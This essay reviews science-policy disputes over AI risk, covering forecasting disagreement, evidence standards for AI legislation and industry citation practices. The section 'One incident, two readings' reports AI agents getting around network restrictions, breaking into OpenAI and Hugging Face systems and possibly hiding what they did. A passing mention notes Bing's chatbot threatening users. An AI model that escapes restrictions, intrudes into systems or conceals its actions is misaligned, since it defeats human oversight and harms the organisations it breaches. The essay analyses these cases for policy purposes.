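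### Why forecasters disagree

*The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) analysed the institute's earlier surveys. About half of the variation in the forecasts came from each expert's own uncertainty, and the other half came from disagreement between experts. Research could therefore make every expert more confident, and their forecasts could still differ widely.

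Some of the disagreement is about what the measurements mean. METR's *Forecasting Impacts of AI Acceleration* (2025), a pilot survey of eight specialists in AI forecasting and ten superforecasters, starts by observing that people who accept the same tests of AI's research ability draw very different conclusions from them. People can also make similar forecasts for incompatible reasons. In Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*, some panellists attribute the boom in data centres to a financial bubble, while others expect AI agents to let companies earn much more without hiring.

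METR's November report became an informal test of this question, because several writers published their interpretations within weeks. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, concluded that "We are running out of time." Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, thought it gave strong reason to expect AI research to be automated sooner, but only moderate reason to expect that automated research would then speed itself up until it produced superintelligence. Tadepalli had written an explainer that largely confirmed METR's findings, but in *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027* (2026) rejected the forecast that Lifland and colleagues had drawn from them. METR had studied progress towards automating AI research, not whether automated researchers could quickly master every other field, where they might need data that takes a long time to collect.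 Anyone who expected progress to stall at that point therefore had no reason to change their mind.

This only partly resembles what Sarewitz calls an excess of objectivity. In his example, one side could cite American emissions and the other American forests. The writers who discussed METR's report mostly accepted the same document, but they had no tested theory of what would follow from it. The report also shifted the views of several of them in the same direction, which research on GM crops has not usually done.

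Forecasts about AI also have the advantage that events can prove them wrong fairly soon. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* found that the median forecasts for 2025 were right or fairly close on four tests of AI performance, but 20 percentage points too low on a fifth, a cybersecurity test.

A forecast that can be confirmed only when the technology arrives does little to help people prepare for it. People who agreed on the date could also still disagree about policy. Lifland and colleagues expect so much to happen in 2027 that they want AI companies to pause or slow down. A government that feared falling behind a rival could treat the same date as a reason to hurry.

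### The pedigree of a date

Someone who sees only "2050" and "2027" cannot tell how well founded either number is. The table presents the institute's forecast as a NUSAP entry. The assessment and pedigree scores are illustrative. They use the four criteria from the Dutch paint study, but no expert panel has reviewed them.

| Part | Entry |
|---|---|
| Numeral | 2050 |
| Unit | Year in which most of the institute's panellists would agree that AGI exists |
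| Spread | 25% chance by 2039 and 75% by 2065, if it happens before 2100 |
| Assessment (illustrative) | A fair record of expert opinion, but a weak guide to the actual year |
| Pedigree (illustrative) | Proxy 2, empirical basis 1, method 2, validation 1 |

The proxy score is 2 because panellists were predicting one another's opinions rather than something an instrument could measure. Empirical basis gets 1, the score for an educated guess. Expert surveys are an acceptable but disputed method, and their wording matters. According to comments on *Introducing LEAP*, the Forecasting Research Institute had presented predicted shares of the panel's votes as probabilities, which it later corrected. Validation gets 1 because successful forecasts for a single year are only an indirect check on a forecast for 2050. The average is 1.5 out of 4, a strength of about 0.4.

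The spread of dates assumes that AGI will arrive before 2100, which the median expert gave an 80 per cent chance. Combining the medians gives a rough chance of 0.8 × 0.5, or 40 per cent, that it arrives by 2050. The chance reaches 50 per cent some time between 2050 and 2065. A newspaper that reported "experts expect AGI by 2050" would overstate their confidence.

The AI Futures Project's forecast would probably not score much better. Lifland and colleagues tried several methods, most of which gave dates between February 2027 and mid-2028 for the arrival of a superhuman AI researcher. This agreement is weaker confirmation than it seems, because several of the methods depend on data about Anthropic, and one extrapolates people's own reports of how much AI speeds up their work. If those data are misleading, several of the methods will be wrong together.

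### One incident, two readings

In September 2026 the UN's scientific panel published a brief about a single event. Between May and July, AI agents that OpenAI was training and testing got around network restrictions and broke into parts of the company's own systems and parts of those of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models.

The press release for the brief, Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together* (2026), gives two readings of this event. The "default interpretation" is that people overlooked basic cybersecurity. The panel is more worried that the way companies now train agents can give them goals of their own, and lead them to break safety instructions deliberately and hide what they have done. OpenAI mainly needs better security if the first reading is the whole story, but if the second is right, security will work only until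 agents become capable enough to get past it. According to Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's *AI Agents, Misalignment and the Risk of Losing Human Control*, the brief does not estimate how likely a severe loss of control is or when it might happen, and it offers options from fields such as aviation and nuclear power instead of recommendations.

Tucker, Dignum and Ericson (2026) objected in *The UN's AI Panel Sees Misalignment. We See Corporate (Mis)Behavior* that the panel had moved the blame from the company to the model. In their view, the agents did what their makers had built them to do, because harmful shortcuts are the logical route for a system with a fixed goal, no legitimate way to reach it and weakly enforced rules. They thought corporate liability was enough reason to act, without relying on a contested story about catastrophe. The brief had discussed liability,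 but noted that courts would struggle to decide what had caused a harm, what counted as reasonable care, and who should pay when losses were too large for one firm.

Part of this dispute is about responsibility, and a more detailed log of what the agents did would not resolve it. Treating responsibility as a purely technical question would be scientization. But researchers can test the panel's two readings. They could put agents with the same training on a well-secured network and see whether they still look for a way out and conceal it, then change the training and repeat the test. Both readings may be right, since a company can be careless about both its network and its training. Tucker and colleagues' explanation of the shortcuts is also close to what many researchers mean by misalignment. The brief itself, in a passage Tucker and colleagues quote, attributes the agents' behaviour to "deliberate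 corporate choices".

### How much evidence should a law require?

The argument over evidence had already affected legislation. In September 2024 Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047, a California bill that would have made developers of the most expensive AI models take precautions against catastrophic harm. He said the state's approach had to rest on "empirical evidence and science". The same year, Rishi Bommasani of Stanford University and 16 co-authors argued that "highly committal" policies should require strong evidence of risk.

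Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, compared such calls to the tobacco and fossil fuel industries' campaigns for delay. They quoted a 1965 congressional hearing on tobacco, a 1990 paper against climate action and a 2024 letter against SB 1047, and asked readers to guess which was which. They also complained that five of Bommasani's group had not disclosed their ties to technology companies.

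The guessing game proves little, because the evidence sometimes is too weak, and people who say so use much the same words whether or not they are right. The complaint about disclosure is better, but a hidden interest is a reason to check an argument, not proof that the argument is wrong.

Their main argument, which does not depend on anyone's motives, is that evidence about AI will not simply accumulate while governments wait, because companies decide what to release. When Microsoft's Bing chatbot threatened some users in 2023, the company fixed the problem but never published a report on what went wrong. A good safety record can also mislead. The space shuttle *Challenger* had flown nine successful missions before it exploded in 1986.

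Casper and colleagues distinguish substantive regulation, which limits what developers may do with AI, from process regulation, which governs how they go about it. In the food industry, banning an ingredient is substantive regulation, while requiring a nutrition label is process regulation. Weak evidence can justify postponing the ban, but it is a reason to introduce the label. They list 15 process regulations, including registration of advanced models, independent risk assessments, incident reports and protection for whistleblowers. By their count in February 2025, Britain, Canada and the United States had each fully adopted only one, a government institute for AI.

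They answer the objection that disclosure could lead to stricter rules by saying that this would happen only if the information persuaded policymakers. That is a good answer in principle, but they are too quick to treat the burden of disclosure as negligible, since someone in government has to read all the reports and recognise a bad one.

Philosophers also asked how likely a disaster must be before it deserves attention. Price (2023) argued in *Big Bang, Low Bar* that the worse the disaster, the smaller the probability that people can safely ignore. He suggested the risk in commercial aviation, about one serious accident in 10 million flights, as a crude upper limit on the risk people can ignore from AI that might threaten the human species. NASA's managers aimed for a 1 in 100,000 chance of losing a shuttle, while its engineers put the real risk at about 1 in 100.

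Price's principle follows from inductive risk, but one could object that it would let anyone stop anything by describing a large enough catastrophe. He answers that the probabilities people give for an AI disaster are far from tiny. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, two Princeton researchers whom Casper and colleagues quote, think such estimates are not meaningful because there are no past data to check them against. Price would say that people who manage risks always work with rough and contested probabilities, and that doing nothing is also a choice. His principle covers when to take a risk seriously, not what to do about it, so it supports a ban less clearly than it supports requiring companies to investigate.

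A post on Planned Obsolescence, a blog about AI, defends strict standards for scientific evidence even though its author fears that AI could kill everyone. Scientists, like courts, exclude some perfectly good evidence because people are biased and have interests to protect. If governments relaxed these standards, the author expects vaccine bans would be a more likely result than careful rules for AI. The author also worries that strict standards of evidence may be too slow, and hopes scientists can agree on enough to justify serious technical standards in time.

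These positions conflict less than they seem to. A regulator can keep a high standard for what counts as established and still act on evidence that falls short of it, as long as she says so. She can say, "We do not know whether this model is dangerous, so its maker must test it and publish the results," without loosening scientific norms.

By June 2025 the two sides had come much closer. After the veto, Newsom asked for expert advice, and Bommasani, Singer and colleagues (2025) responded with *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*. They wrote that evidence includes theory, simulations and historical comparisons as well as observed harm, since people can predict what a nuclear weapon would do without watching one explode. They noted that experts looking at the same partial evidence on risks such as AI-enabled biological attacks placed serious harm anywhere from a few months to decades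 away. They recommended disclosure, independent evaluation, whistleblower protection and incident reporting, all of which are on Casper and colleagues' list.

Newsom signed a narrower law, SB 53, in September 2025. Since January 2026 it has required large developers to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents within 15 days, and it protects whistleblowers. New York's RAISE Act will require reports within 72 hours when it takes effect in January 2027, according to The Paypers (2026). An Illinois law will require annual independent audits of these companies from 2028, the first state law to do so according to the law firm Morrison Foerster (2026). Legislators passed all three without waiting for experts to agree on how dangerous AI is. As with acid rain, they had found an option that more people could accept.

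### Who supplies the evidence?

Companies often ask for evidence-based policy, but in one study they cited fewer sources than most other groups did. Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues (2026), in *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation*, analysed 2,664 comments sent to US federal agencies in response to 40 proposed rules and requests for information. Among comments of equal length, those from universities, government bodies, civil society groups and trade associations contained 1.7 to 2.4 times as many citations as those from businesses. Only individuals cited less than businesses. Universities cited research articles about eight times as often as businesses did.

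Tran and colleagues think this "conflicts deeply" with industry's calls for evidence-based policy. They describe civil society groups as honest brokers, Pielke's term for experts who widen the range of choices, and businesses as advocates for a particular choice. Their citation counts are not enough to support these conclusions, because they did not examine how commenters used the studies they cited. A campaign group can cite 50 studies that all favour the same policy. Tran and colleagues also did not check whether the businesses that cited little were the ones that had demanded evidence.

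The study is more informative about the fear that companies overwhelm regulators with technical material, which they did not do in these comments. However, 38 organisations of various kinds accounted for more than half of the citations that commenters made to their own work. Nobody yet knows how much any of this influenced the agencies, since many of the proposals have not led to a rule.

### How AI differs from climate change

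Climate scientists cannot rerun the last century without coal, but AI researchers can run the same model thousands of times, change one thing and compare the results. This weakens the case for Sarewitz's pessimism about research, because a good experiment can rule out an explanation as well as add one. But researchers can test only existing models. To test directly whether people could control a system much more capable than themselves, someone would have to build one. Weinberg's radiation experiment was impractical because it would have needed too many mice, whereas this one might cause the disaster it was meant to rule out.

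AI changes quickly, which strengthens the case against waiting for proof. Scientists took more than 40 years to narrow the range for climate sensitivity, but the physics of carbon dioxide didn't change in that time. In early 2025 METR ran a randomised trial in which AI tools seemed to make experienced programmers slightly slower. According to the Planned Obsolescence post, when METR tried to study tools from late 2025, participants dropped out or changed what they worked on because they did not want to do their normal tasks without AI. Forecasts also go out of date quickly. In spring 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute's median expert predicted that the longest time horizon at the end of the year would be 3.4 hours, and a model reached 3.1 hours before the survey had closed.

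Regulators often see such research before other specialists have reviewed it. Preprints made up 42 per cent of the research citations that Tran and colleagues counted. All this fits Funtowicz and Ravetz's description of urgent decisions on uncertain facts. It counts against Sarewitz's "quiet period", because people who stopped discussing the science for a year would come back to different facts. Wynne's argument is also weaker here, because nobody has the lifetime's experience of a new model that the Cumbrian farmers had of sheep. Nurses and teachers do, however, know a great deal about the places where people will use it.

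Anyone with the right instrument can measure carbon dioxide in the air, but AI companies control access to their best models and training records. Too few facts about these models are public to create an excess of objectivity. Jasanoff's questions about who defines a risk matter more here, because a company that chooses its own tests also helps decide what counts as dangerous.

The theory behind AI risk is also less settled than the theory behind climate change. Arrhenius calculated in 1896 that carbon dioxide would warm the planet, and a century later the few scientists who disputed the danger owed much of their prominence to industry money. No comparable calculation shows that a model's abilities would lead to a catastrophe. Price thinks people should take the risk very seriously but acknowledges that there are major figures on both sides. The comparison with tobacco therefore fits companies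 that withhold evidence about the danger better than it fits scientists who doubt it.
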